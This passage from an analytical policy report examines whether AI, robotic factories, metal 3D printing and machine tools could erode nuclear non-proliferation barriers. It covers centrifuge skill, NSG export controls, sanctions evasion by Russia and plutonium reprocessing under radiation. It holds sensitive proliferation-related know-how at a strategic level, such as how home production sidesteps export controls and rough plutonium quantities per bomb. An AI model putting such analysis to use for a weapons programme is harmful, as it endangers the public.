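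On the other hand, the visiting expert had built the laser, while a general-purpose AI has learned mainly from what people wrote down. It has to infer whatever they left out or discover it by experiment. AI is already good enough at solving unfamiliar technical problems that these gaps are no longer a strong reason to think it will fail. But because some of them can only be filled by experiment, a chatbot is much less useful without a well-equipped workshop.

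### Trials with people and robots

No published trial has tested whether AI helps people build centrifuges. The nearest controlled experiment with people comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of practical laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

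AI made no clear difference to the main result. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so it may have helped considerably or hindered slightly.

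This is good evidence that a model's high scores on written biology tests do not guarantee success at the laboratory bench. The evidence applies only partly to centrifuges. Both kinds of work require manual skill, and both involve failures with many possible causes. But a national programme would employ trained engineers for years, while the trial's participants were beginners who worked for a few weeks. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Models from late 2026 are much more capable, so the trial probably understates what AI could add now.

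A smaller experiment was closer to engineering. In *Project Fetch* (2025), the AI company Anthropic split eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked both to program a robot dog. The team that could use the company's model Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, which involves a lot of confusing documentation. Two teams are too few for firm conclusions, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the result fits the idea that AI helps most with software and data problems, and building a reliable machine involves much more than those.

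Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained robot arms on tasks such as fitting components into a computer's motherboard, assembling furniture and mounting a belt on pulleys (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The robots practised on the real objects while a person occasionally stepped in to correct them. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained only to imitate people, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

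The robots learned a physical skill that nobody had written down, which weakens the idea that delicate assembly will always need human hands. But the robots got feedback within seconds, because a component was either in its slot or it wasn't. A slightly flawed centrifuge can look perfect when it leaves the workshop and break down months later, and learning by trial and error is far slower when results take that long.

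### Copying a skill

Once a robot has learned a task, its owner can copy the software to other robots of the same type in minutes. Human skill spreads by apprenticeship, which took years for each new designer at the weapons laboratories. That skill is also lost when people retire, while stored software remains available. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that the world could lose the craft of making nuclear weapons would be much weaker if software preserved part of that craft.

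People have long built skill into equipment. Dennis cites PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a standard machine, which a laboratory can now buy and learn to use. But PCR had thousands of legitimate users whose experience and money helped perfect the equipment, while centrifuges have only a few operators, who guard what they know.

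A copied skill may also need adjustment in a new workplace. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that no two batches of material are quite the same, that suppliers disappear or change their products, and that they had seen supposedly equivalent parts behave differently. Software tuned to one factory would therefore work better in another with the same robots, tools and suppliers than in a workshop full of mixed second-hand equipment. Stored skill could also slowly go out of date as materials and suppliers change.

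Somebody also has to produce the first copy. Simulation can shorten that work, but the American weapons laboratories didn't trust a new simulation program until it could reproduce the results of past tests. A centrifuge programme would likewise need data from real machines, and some of those data take time to collect, no matter who or what analyses them.

To confirm that they had halved a failure rate of 20 per cent a year, engineers would need to run about 200 of the old machines and 200 of the new ones for a year, by the usual statistical standards. To get the answer in a month, they would need about 2,200 of each, because so few machines fail in any one month. A well-equipped team could probably use fewer, because good sensors show signs of wear before a machine fails. AI alone could plan better experiments, but running more of them would take more machines, which robotic factories could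 supply. An owner who could make thousands of test machines cheaply could save some of the time that Iran spent learning from a smaller number.

Organisations that already run centrifuge plants are best placed to produce a first copy of this know-how, because they have decades of records and experienced staff who can correct an AI's mistakes. If they train robots to do the work, someone could for the first time steal their skill whole. A thief who copied a working factory's software would get much of what Khan's drawings left out, and would mainly need robots similar enough to run it.

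## Do 3D printers and advanced machine tools defeat controls on listed items?

Export controls depend on countries having to import what they cannot make. Officials can stop a crate of centrifuge parts at a border, or at least find out who ordered it, but they have no shipment of parts to intercept if a factory makes them from a digital file and a stock of metal. Specialists have argued since about 2015 over whether 3D printers create this problem. Robotic factories would make the problem larger because they would combine printers with lathes, milling machines, furnaces and measuring equipment.

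### The two lists

The main lists come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which 48 governments coordinate their nuclear exports. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device and showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann explain in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (2025) that the group is informal and its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own licences.

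The group describes its rules in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The first list, from 1978, covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Officials call it the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. An item belongs on the list if it was "especially designed or prepared", a phrase from the NPT, to process, use or produce fissile material. A centrifuge rotor meets that test, but the lathe that shaped it does not, because other customers use the same kind of lathe to make pump shafts.

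In the early 1990s the suppliers learned that an NPT member had taken advantage of this difference. According to the IAEA document, the country had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build trigger-list items itself. The document does not name the country, but the description fits Iraq. The suppliers responded in 1992 with a second list, for dual-use items. Governments have therefore already rewritten their rules once to deal with controlled parts being made on uncontrolled machines.

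Entries on the dual-use list are narrowly worded and describe an item by its technical performance, regardless of the buyer's purpose. The group lists only items that it considers both "significant" and "controllable". The basic difficulty with listing general-purpose equipment is that a machine that many firms sell to thousands of workshops may be significant without being controllable.

Since no list can name everything, the NSG added a catch-all rule in 2004. It gives governments a basis for controlling an unlisted item if the item is, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Such a rule can cover any machine, but it takes effect only once somebody suspects that kind of use. Some countries put more of the responsibility on the exporter. Flanders and Wallonia, for example, require a licence as soon as an exporter has grounds for suspicion (European Commission, 2026).

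The lists also cover knowledge. If a company needs a licence to export a part, it also cannot freely email the information needed to make it or send an engineer to explain it. For a 3D printer, that information includes the build file, which contains the digital instructions for making the part. Governments have controlled such transfers for decades but have found the rules hard to enforce, because emails do not pass through customs. Companies also struggle to judge how detailed a drawing must be before it needs a licence.

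Export licensing mostly permits trade. EU countries authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3 per cent of the EU's goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The NSG's members say they have refused listed items to few NPT members. A control that treated every capable machine as a nuclear danger would reverse this practice. It would also anger developing countries, many of which, Maletta and colleagues report, already regard the NSG as a cartel that keeps technology from them.

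### When the part never crosses a border

A country that cannot make centrifuge parts has to order them repeatedly from abroad, and each order is a chance for someone to notice. If it buys a machine that can make them, it places one order, possibly for an unlisted item with an innocent explanation. Export controls then don't apply to the parts, because the country makes them itself.

Machines that could help make more machines would weaken the controls further. Suppose a country imports one set of factory equipment that can produce nine tenths of another set, and the stock doubles every year. After five years it has 32 sets, but it has imported only the first set and a tenth of each of the other 31, or 4.1 sets in all. A licensing officer who approved the first sale would unknowingly have approved the other 31 sets. Foreign suppliers would see orders for only about an eighth of the equipment,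 mostly for components instead of complete machines.

Export controls do not cover a part that stays in the country, but safeguards still apply to some domestic manufacturing. Under the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access, a state must declare any factory that makes centrifuge rotors or assembles centrifuges. A state that omits a factory breaks a legal obligation, and inspectors who learn of the site can ask to visit it. By the end of 2024, the protocol was in force in 142 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements.

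### The argument over 3D printing

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. In the usual method for metal, a laser melts a pattern into a thin bed of powder, the machine spreads more powder on top, and the laser melts the next layer. The same printer can make a bracket and then a valve without new moulds or tools.

Grant Christopher of King's College London warned in the *Strategic Trade Review* in 2015 that this flexibility challenged nuclear export controls. The same year, Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe published *3-D Printing the Bomb?* in *The Washington Quarterly*. They feared that a state could obtain build files, print sensitive components domestically and leave less evidence for foreign intelligence agencies than if it bought the parts. Both papers were mainly about where the technology might lead.

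In *Is Three-Dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?* (2017), Robert Kelley thought the danger much smaller. He had managed plutonium research and a centrifuge programme at the Livermore laboratory and later led IAEA work in Iraq and Libya. He called Christopher's paper technically rigorous but considered printing a complete nuclear weapon not credible. He expected printing to offer at best another way to make non-critical centrifuge parts. A printed part can match the drawing and still have different material properties from a forged and machined one. Someone could print a metal model of an entire centrifuge to see how the pieces fit, but it would fail when spun.

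A year later Brockmann and Kelley (2018), in *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing licensing officials and technical experts. They found that printing was far advanced in aerospace and useful for missiles. For centrifuges, they thought printing suited only some components and supporting equipment, and would probably work much worse than easier methods for other uses. They also found that export controls covered almost none of the modern printing techniques, though they covered some of the lasers, metal powders and technical data that printers use.

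Experts at a workshop in Berlin in April 2018 agreed that the nuclear risk from 3D printing was low. *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Stanley Center's summary of their discussion, reports that developing one new metal part could take several years of research, that the same machine did not always produce the same result twice, and that printed parts still needed heat treatment, machining and polishing. For most nuclear components the participants had studied, printing did not compete with ordinary manufacturing on cost, speed, safety or performance. They expected printing to change which skills a factory needed but not to make skill unnecessary.

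This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kelley wrote one of the sceptical papers and co-wrote another. The Stanley Center also acknowledges that there was little public evidence of how far nuclear programmes had adopted printing, so the low estimate of risk partly reflected a lack of data. The comparison with ordinary manufacturing shows that a country with free access to good machine tools has little reason to print an inferior part, but a country under embargo might accept a slow, expensive method if it could get nothing better and the part worked. Kelley's point about material properties is therefore stronger than the points about cost, because it bears on whether the part works at all.

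Volpe's later paper, *Dual-Use Distinguishability* (2019), examines what rival governments can infer from a nuclear programme's factories. Specialised equipment gives some indication of its owner's plans, but a factory that can switch quickly from civilian to military work gives much less. An honest owner therefore has trouble reassuring its neighbours, while a dishonest one can wait longer before revealing its plans. This holds even if nobody ever prints a centrifuge part. The argument fits robotic factories better than the printers of 2019, which needed a great deal of human work to switch between most products.

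### Metal printing in 2026

The sceptics were judging the machines of 2017 and 2018, and some of their objections have since weakened. One was that printers were too slow and expensive to suit mass production, while a centrifuge plant needs thousands of identical parts. In 2025 Apple began printing all the titanium cases for its watches, which sell in very large numbers. Apple says printing uses half as much titanium as cutting the cases from solid metal. Each of its machines uses several lasers at once, and automated systems inspect the results.

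Cheap machines would weaken this objection further. If a part takes two days to print, one printer would need 55 years to make 10,000 of them, but 55 printers could make them in a year. A company would look for a faster process long before it bought 55 printers, but an owner whose robots could build printers might build the 55 instead.

Apple's success is weaker evidence about unfamiliar parts. A watch case has to be strong and look perfect, but it does not have to withstand years of extreme stress, and Apple could spend years refining a single design. Manufacturers do print demanding parts for aircraft engines, rockets and missiles, usually after long testing programmes. American officials evidently thought printing was already good enough to deserve controls, but they wrote in 2024 that more precise printers would eventually allow military performance beyond what current machines could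 realistically achieve.

Printed parts also need finishing. Workers or machines must clear away loose powder, cut the part free, and often heat-treat and machine it. In 2018 this was a good reason to doubt that somebody with only a printer could make much, but it is a weak reason to doubt a general-purpose factory, which would have the other machines too. It also matters little whether printing alone can make the hardest parts of a centrifuge, because a robotic factory would print whatever suited printing and use older methods for the rest.

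### Machine tools

Those older methods mostly involve machine tools, which shape metal by cutting or grinding it. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952, and computer-controlled tools now do much of the world's precision machining. They start with solid metal of known properties and suit long runs of identical parts. Every country known to have built centrifuges did so without modern metal printing, so machine tools have always been more relevant to a centrifuge plant than printers.

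The NSG's dual-use list has included the more capable machine tools since 1992. It leaves out many ordinary ones because controlling them all would mean licensing much of the world's engineering trade.

Controls on these machines have failed before, even when the rules were clear. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for making submarine propellers, with controllers from Norway's Kongsberg. Western rules prohibited the sale, so the sellers falsely described the machines as simpler models. Later in the decade Matrix Churchill, a British toolmaker that Iraq had secretly bought, supplied Iraqi arms factories with computer-controlled lathes. British ministers wanted the trade. Prosecutors charged three of the company's executives with misleading the licensing office, but the trial collapsed in 1992 after a former minister admitted that the government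 had known the lathes might have military uses.

Iraq had good machines but too few people who could use them well, and AI is starting to do some of the work of such people. The British company CloudNC sells software that, by its own estimate, automates up to 80 per cent of the programming for many machined parts. The rest probably includes the hardest decisions, so the software does not yet replace a good machinist. But Iraq's shortage of skill would have made an embargo on its tools more effective, and AI would reduce that effect.

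### Russia's supply since 2022

Russia is the largest recent test of machine tool controls. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments, Japan and several others banned sales of many industrial goods to Russia. The EU's restrictions include industrial machinery, according to the European Commission's *Goods, services with military and civil purpose (“dual-use goods and services”)*. Russia makes few advanced machine tools itself. In 2024 the research group Rhodus examined Russian missile factories and found that they depended heavily on imported computer-controlled machines, many from Europe and Japan.

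Chinese suppliers filled much of the gap. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that China's monthly shipments of computer-controlled tools to Russia had risen from $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. Western machines also kept arriving through third countries. By Ukrainian and Western estimates, Russian missile production increased during the war despite the controls.

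Export controls did raise Russia's costs. Researchers at the Bank of Finland calculated that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods nearly doubled for Russian buyers after the invasion of Ukraine, while other customers paid only slightly more. Rising import figures in dollars therefore overstate how many machines Russia received. Russia may also have had to accept lower quality, because Chinese toolmakers are weaker at making the most precise machines.

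Russia's existing machines gave it time to adjust. If a country's machine tools last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, four years of a perfect embargo would still leave it with 80 per cent of them. Export controls restrict new purchases, so they take effect more slowly against a well-equipped country than against one starting from nothing.

A small state seeking a centrifuge plant would need far fewer machines than Russia does, which makes smuggling easier, but it would probably not have a large industrial power willing to supply it openly. China and Russia both belong to the NSG, so the nuclear rules have at least formal support from countries that reject the sanctions on Russia. The Russian case is therefore good evidence that controls fail when a major producer stays out, but weaker evidence about what happens when all the major producers take part. Even then, some of them might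 not enforce the rules against a friendly government.

### Lists without consensus

The NSG changes its lists only by consensus, so any of its 48 members can block a change. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Brockmann and Kelley's paper, reports that Russia has been vetoing new list entries in the three control groups it belongs to: the NSG, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. American engagement has also weakened. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

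The NSG still updates its lists, but its presentation (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026) gives only one change from its 2025 meeting, a revision of the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand. A three-year review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments. One year's work is not comparable with a full review, and the single change might only mean that the lists needed little revision. Still, a technical correction to one entry is a small response to a period in which metal printing entered mass production and AI began to program machine tools.

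Governments are slow to change controls even when they agree. The group sends its changes to the IAEA for publication every three years, and each member may wait for publication before acting. The Stanley Center notes that the process can take several years from proposal to national regulation. A technology expert first raised additive manufacturing in one of the control groups in 2010. If robotic production doubled every year or two, it could grow several-fold while officials agreed on the wording of an entry.

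Governments that wanted faster action have bypassed the veto by imposing their own controls. In September 2024 the United States did this for certain metal printers, along with quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) requires a licence for every destination but exempts countries that have adopted equivalent rules. The exemption rewards allies for adopting the same controls without needing Russia's agreement.

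In Europe, several countries first adopted separate lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and notes that such lists can differ in coverage. The EU then updated its common list. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), officials blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes the international groups had agreed in 2024, and added items that all the member states had accepted among themselves. ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, from the University of Liège, reports that these include metal 3D printing systems and some of the associated powders. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025. A further update a year later added equipment for printing with energetic materials (explosives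 and propellants), according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

These measures close part of the gap that Brockmann and Kelley found in 2018. However, they mostly serve conventional military purposes, and the United States justified them by citing aircraft, missiles and engines. They also do not bind China, which makes its own metal printers and has never joined Wassenaar. A group of willing countries can act quickly, but a buyer they refuse may be able to buy elsewhere. If the NSG adopted the same entry, China would be expected to apply it too.

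### Which controls would keep their force

General-purpose automation would affect each kind of control differently.

| What the control covers | What it depends on | Effect of general-purpose automation |
|---|---|---|
| Finished centrifuge parts | The buyer cannot make them | Loses most of its force against anyone with a capable factory |
| Printers and machine tools | Few makers, all cooperating | Holds for a while, then weakens as machines help to make more machines |
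| Lasers, controllers and other hard-to-make components | Very few suppliers | Keeps its force longest among equipment controls |
| Design files | Noticing an electronic transfer | Already weak, and weaker if AI can produce the design |
| Technical help from people and firms | Knowing who is helping whom | Still useful, though less often decisive |
| Unlisted goods, under catch-all rules | A supplier or official who becomes suspicious | Useful for purchases, useless for home production |

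Controls on components would last longest, because even a largely self-sufficient industry would probably still buy the parts that are hardest to make from a few foreign firms. The 2024 American rule already covers both the printers and their specially designed components. Suppliers also keep leverage over buyers after a sale, because lasers and controllers eventually fail and any country that can't make every part itself will need replacements.

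Controls on special metals would also keep some force, as with rotor materials. Brockmann and Kelley also recommended controls on specialised printing powders, but these have a narrower effect than controls on the metal itself, since a user can often machine the part from a solid piece.

Controls are weakest for design files, because the existing rules assume that somebody who has a controlled design sends it to somebody who does not. If an AI system worked out the design from public science and local experiments, no controlled file would cross a border. The knowledge in a widely published AI model would also be difficult to control, because export rules generally exempt information that is already public. Controls on the original centrifuge designs would still keep an AI from starting with a finished design.

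Catch-all rules could adapt better than lists, because they apply to an item's purpose instead of its technical specifications. Like any other exporter, the owner of an automated factory would need a licence to sell a part abroad if they suspected it was for a weapons programme. But the participants in Berlin thought that a firm printing parts to order might make and deliver a controlled item without recognising it. Export law also wouldn't apply if a customer ordered the part from a factory in its own country. Any check would have to take place at the factory, where the owner could refuse the job or the machine could block it.

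## Would robots remove the radiation barrier to separating plutonium?

Rotors, special metals and machine tools matter mostly for uranium. Plutonium is easier to separate in principle, but radiation from the used reactor fuel that contains it can kill anyone who works close to the fuel. Specialists call this the radiation barrier. Robots might seem to remove this barrier by doing the work instead of people.

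### Why people stay behind a wall

When a uranium atom splits in a reactor, most of the fragments are unstable and give off radiation for years. Some of that radiation passes easily through clothing and thin metal. Someone standing beside unshielded fuel fresh from a power reactor would receive a fatal dose within minutes. Reprocessing adds to the danger because it opens the metal tubes that contain the fragments, which spreads radioactivity through the plant's vessels, pipes and waste.

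Much weaker radiation can still keep people away. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) gives readings of 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour on one floor of a damaged reactor building at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese power station where three reactors melted down in 2011. International guidance limits a nuclear worker to an average of 20 millisieverts a year, which someone on that floor would receive in four to seven hours.

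Engineers solved this problem in the 1940s by having people run the equipment from behind shielding. Hanford's first separation plant started work in December 1944. Its operators sat behind concrete, steered cranes using periscopes, and replaced broken equipment remotely. A few years later Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built mechanical arms that copied the movements of an operator's hands on the other side of a wall. Laboratories still use later versions of these arms. Every country that has separated plutonium for weapons, including India and North Korea, did so without autonomous robots.

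Some governments also cared little about their workers' safety. In the first years of the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, many workers received radiation doses dozens of times today's annual limit, and the plant kept running. Radiation has therefore always been a weaker barrier for governments willing to harm their workers.

Robots would extend this old solution. A crane or a pair of mechanical arms can do only what its designers planned for, while a capable robot could also deal with unexpected problems, such as a stuck valve. This would make a plant easier to design and run, but it would not make anything newly possible.

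### Oak Ridge's four to six months

The size of the radiation barrier became a political question in the United States in 1977. On 7 April, President Jimmy Carter announced that the country would "defer indefinitely" the commercial reprocessing of used fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. The government also wanted other countries to refrain from reprocessing, because plants that separate plutonium for power stations can also supply it for bombs.

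Less than five months later, a memorandum from Oak Ridge National Laboratory outlined a small, simple plant and estimated that a country could build it and start it up in four to six months. If that was right, refusing a country a commercial plant would offer limited protection, because a government with used fuel could build a crude plant whenever it wanted.

*Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the claim. It separated whether a country could build such a plant from how quickly and secretly it could do so. It concluded fairly firmly that, given enough time, many countries without nuclear weapons had the technical ability to build one or could acquire it.

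Specialists disagreed widely about how quickly this could be done. The auditors concluded that a time of four to six months, "although not highly probable, is credible under some circumstances". The American agencies involved disputed that a country could do it secretly, and thought that building and running the plant would carry a substantial risk of detection. The auditors had limited access to information about detection, and noted that it had gaps.

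Nobody is publicly known to have tested the estimate. It came from one of the world's most experienced nuclear laboratories. The laboratory's staff could judge better than most what a crude plant might leave out, but they may have underestimated how long beginners would need. The estimate is also for construction time, so it gives little information about the preparation beforehand, such as training operators and rehearsing the work on harmless material.

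The auditors did not think quick, secret plants should weigh heavily in decisions about whether to allow reprocessing, because American policy was mainly about the spread of legitimate plants. They concluded instead that governments needed to deter countries from diverting used fuel. That assumes it is better to guard the fuel than the ability to process it. The assumption looks stronger now, because AI and robots could supply some of the skill and labour that a hurried programme in 1978 would have lacked.

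### Fukushima's gram of debris

The best public evidence on what robots can do in strong radiation comes from cleaning up old nuclear sites. The hardest of these cleanups is at Fukushima Daiichi, where three melted reactors contain 880 tons of debris, a mixture of fuel and melted structural parts, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026).

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned to take a first sample in 2021. In August 2024 it called off an attempt because workers had put the pipes that push the sampling device forward in the wrong order. The next attempt stopped in September when the cameras failed. TEPCO recovered about 0.7 grams that November, using a telescoping device, and about 0.2 grams more in April 2025. *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris* (Marcus, 2026) describes the device.

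Those 0.9 grams are about a billionth of the debris. In October 2026 TEPCO put a larger robotic arm into the same reactor to cut away obstructions and map the inside, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The survey should take about half a year, and the company expects to collect several more grams in 2027. Citing the Japanese press, Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that TEPCO plans to start large-scale debris removal at a different reactor in fiscal 2037.

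Remote handling works much better in another part of the same building. TEPCO began emptying the reactor's storage pool in June 2026 with a remotely controlled crane. By mid-August it had removed all 28 unused fuel assemblies and seven of the 587 used ones, according to the Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). It planned to pause from October, partly to make room in the pool that receives the fuel, and to finish by the end of fiscal 2028.

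The crane's task is easier because the assemblies have known shapes and positions and were designed for lifting, whereas nobody knows exactly what the debris looks like or how firmly it is stuck. A new reprocessing plant would be more like the pool than the melted reactor, since its designers could choose a layout to suit the machines. Fukushima's slow progress with debris therefore overstates the trouble robots would have in a working plant, though it is a fairer guide to what happens after a serious accident in one.

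TEPCO also has reasons to be slow that have little to do with robots. It has to avoid releasing radioactivity, satisfy regulators and find storage for what it removes. At another of the reactors, which still has 392 used fuel assemblies in its pool, workers have not yet cleared the wreckage of the 2011 explosion from the upper floors. Suzuki (2026), in *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*, explains that to clear it, TEPCO would have to build new storage fast enough to keep up with the growing amount of waste.

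People have remotely controlled most of the machines used at Fukushima so far. The Japanese government and TEPCO now want AI to control some of them. Kim reports that they planned to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 and that the economy ministry intended to budget about 400 billion yen. The candidates for AI control included drones, survey robots and pipe-cutting arms, according to Kim. Almost no AI-directed robots have worked at Fukushima yet, so it is weak evidence about how well they would do.

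### Sellafield

Sellafield, in north-west England, is more relevant because it separated plutonium for British weapons from the early 1950s and went on reprocessing fuel until 2022. The official estimate for cleaning it up is £136 billion, and the work is expected to continue into the next century.

Staff at Sellafield already use four-legged robots to inspect and map places that are dangerous for people. Removing the waste is slower. One silo from the early 1950s had no proper way to be emptied, so engineers cut openings in its side and sent a crane's grab through them. They took out the first waste in 2023. In June 2025 a British parliamentary committee found that Sellafield had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste from its most hazardous old buildings.

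The site's managers are still investing in robotics. World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026) describes a new simulation facility in West Cumbria where specialists can plan clean-up work. A separate waste partnership is to carry out £4.6 billion of work over 15 years, according to nuclear-news' *Step forward in £4.6 billion Sellafield nuclear decommissioning programme* (2026). That work includes far more than robotics, but the 15-year schedule suggests that managers do not expect automation to finish the job quickly.

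An accident at Sellafield in 2005 is better evidence of what robots might add to a working plant. A pipe broke inside a sealed room of the THORP reprocessing plant, and about 83 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid leaked onto the floor over several months. The room contained the leak, so nobody was hurt. But no one could walk in to look for it, and staff missed warnings from the instruments. The plant closed for about two years. A robot that inspected the room every day, or an AI that flagged the abnormal instrument readings, would probably have caught the leak much earlier.

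### Radiation damages robots too

Radiation makes electric charge build up inside chips until they malfunction, darkens camera lenses, and makes cable insulation brittle. TEPCO suspected charge build-up when its cameras failed in September 2024. In 2017 it had to withdraw a cleaning robot from the same reactor after about two hours because the camera image was going dark. A second robot got stuck a week later and was never recovered.

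Engineers can use chips built to resist radiation, but these are usually expensive and much less powerful than ordinary chips. It is simpler to keep the delicate parts away from the radiation. Goertz's first arms had no electronics. An AI-directed robot could be designed on the same principle, with its computers behind the wall and only motors, cables and a few sturdy sensors on the radioactive side. A warehouse humanoid would be a poor choice because it has dozens of chips in its head and joints.

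An owner with robot factories could also treat the machines as disposable. If a plant needed one robot working inside at all times and each lasted 200 hours, it would use up about 44 a year. That would be impractical with the specialised machines used at Fukushima, which took years to develop, but it would be a minor expense for a factory that made thousands of robots a year. Each failed robot would still be radioactive waste, and another robot would have to drag it out before it blocked the way. Radiation damage is therefore mostly a problem of cost and design, and cheap manufacturing would reduce the cost.

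### Thirty-three years at Rokkasho

Japan's experience seems to point the other way. In 1993, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited began building a commercial reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, and planned to finish it in 1997. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports 27 postponements since then. The official completion date is now the end of March 2027, but the prefecture's governor said in the spring that the plant would "definitely be delayed" again.

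In July 2026 an official of the national energy agency admitted to the governor that completion might be late, according to the Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). The company was still working on an amended application in September, when the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026), told it to keep preparing its explanations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) reports that construction alone should now cost 3.7 trillion yen (about $25 billion).

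Regulation explains much of the recent delay. Japan tightened its safety rules after the Fukushima accident. The regulator finished examining Rokkasho's basic design in 2020 and then began examining about 700 detailed items. One reason for the 27th postponement was the company's model of how the ground would behave in an earthquake, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024).

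But the plant was already 14 years late when the tsunami struck in 2011, so the new rules can't fully explain the delay. Equipment problems caused much of the earlier delay. The worst known case involved a furnace that seals liquid waste in glass, whose problems halted test operations for about three and a half years. The company still has not shown that the furnace works as required, and wants to put off the demonstration until after the plant is complete.

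A small military plant could avoid most of these problems. It would not need a commercial licence, and a government in a hurry could store the liquid waste in tanks and leave turning it into glass until later, as the Americans did at Hanford. The plant would also be far smaller than Rokkasho. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives a planned output of 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030, at half of full capacity. That would be enough for about 400 bombs a year, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for roughly what a first bomb might take. A programme making two bombs would need half a per cent of that annual output.

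Earlier plants support this distinction. Hanford's first separation plant went from the start of construction to operation in about 18 months, in wartime and with enormous resources. India, with far fewer resources, built a small plant in about three years in the early 1960s and later used its plutonium for the 1974 nuclear test. Rokkasho's 33 years show how long a rich democracy can take to build a very large plant to modern civilian standards. They are not a guide to how long a government that ignored those standards would need.

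### What robots would ease

Robots would help most clearly by reducing workers' radiation dose. If people never enter the dangerous areas, a plant does not have to limit their hours or replace those who reach their dose limit. This matters most to governments that care about their workers, or that could not keep a programme secret if workers fell ill.

Robots would also reduce the number of people a reprocessing plant needs. Operating and maintaining one takes chemists, crane operators, electricians and radiation monitors, all of whom would know what they were working on. AI could do much of the monitoring and robots much of the routine work, so a programme would have fewer skilled people to find and trust, as with centrifuges.

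Robots may help most by making maintenance easier. Designers have had to foresee nearly every failure, because sending someone in to repair a broken part could mean a long shutdown. If robots could improvise repairs, a less experienced team could build a plant with more mistakes and fix them later. This would help a beginner more than an established nuclear power, which already knows where such plants tend to fail.

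### What they would leave

The largest remaining requirement is a reactor and its irradiated fuel. About thirty countries have nuclear power stations, and a few others have research reactors large enough to make significant amounts of plutonium. Everyone else has no irradiated fuel to reprocess. A general-purpose factory might help to build a reactor, but the builder would still need uranium, suitable materials and time for the reactor to make plutonium. Reactors are also hard to hide and easy to bomb. Israel destroyed one in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, before either had produced plutonium for a weapon.

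For countries that do have used fuel, the main obstacle is legal and political. Inspectors count the fuel assemblies and monitor them with cameras and seals, so they would probably detect a large diversion. Some suppliers also take the used fuel back. Russia, for instance, fuels Iran's Bushehr power reactor under an agreement that the used fuel returns to Russia. Robots inside a reprocessing plant would not change either arrangement.

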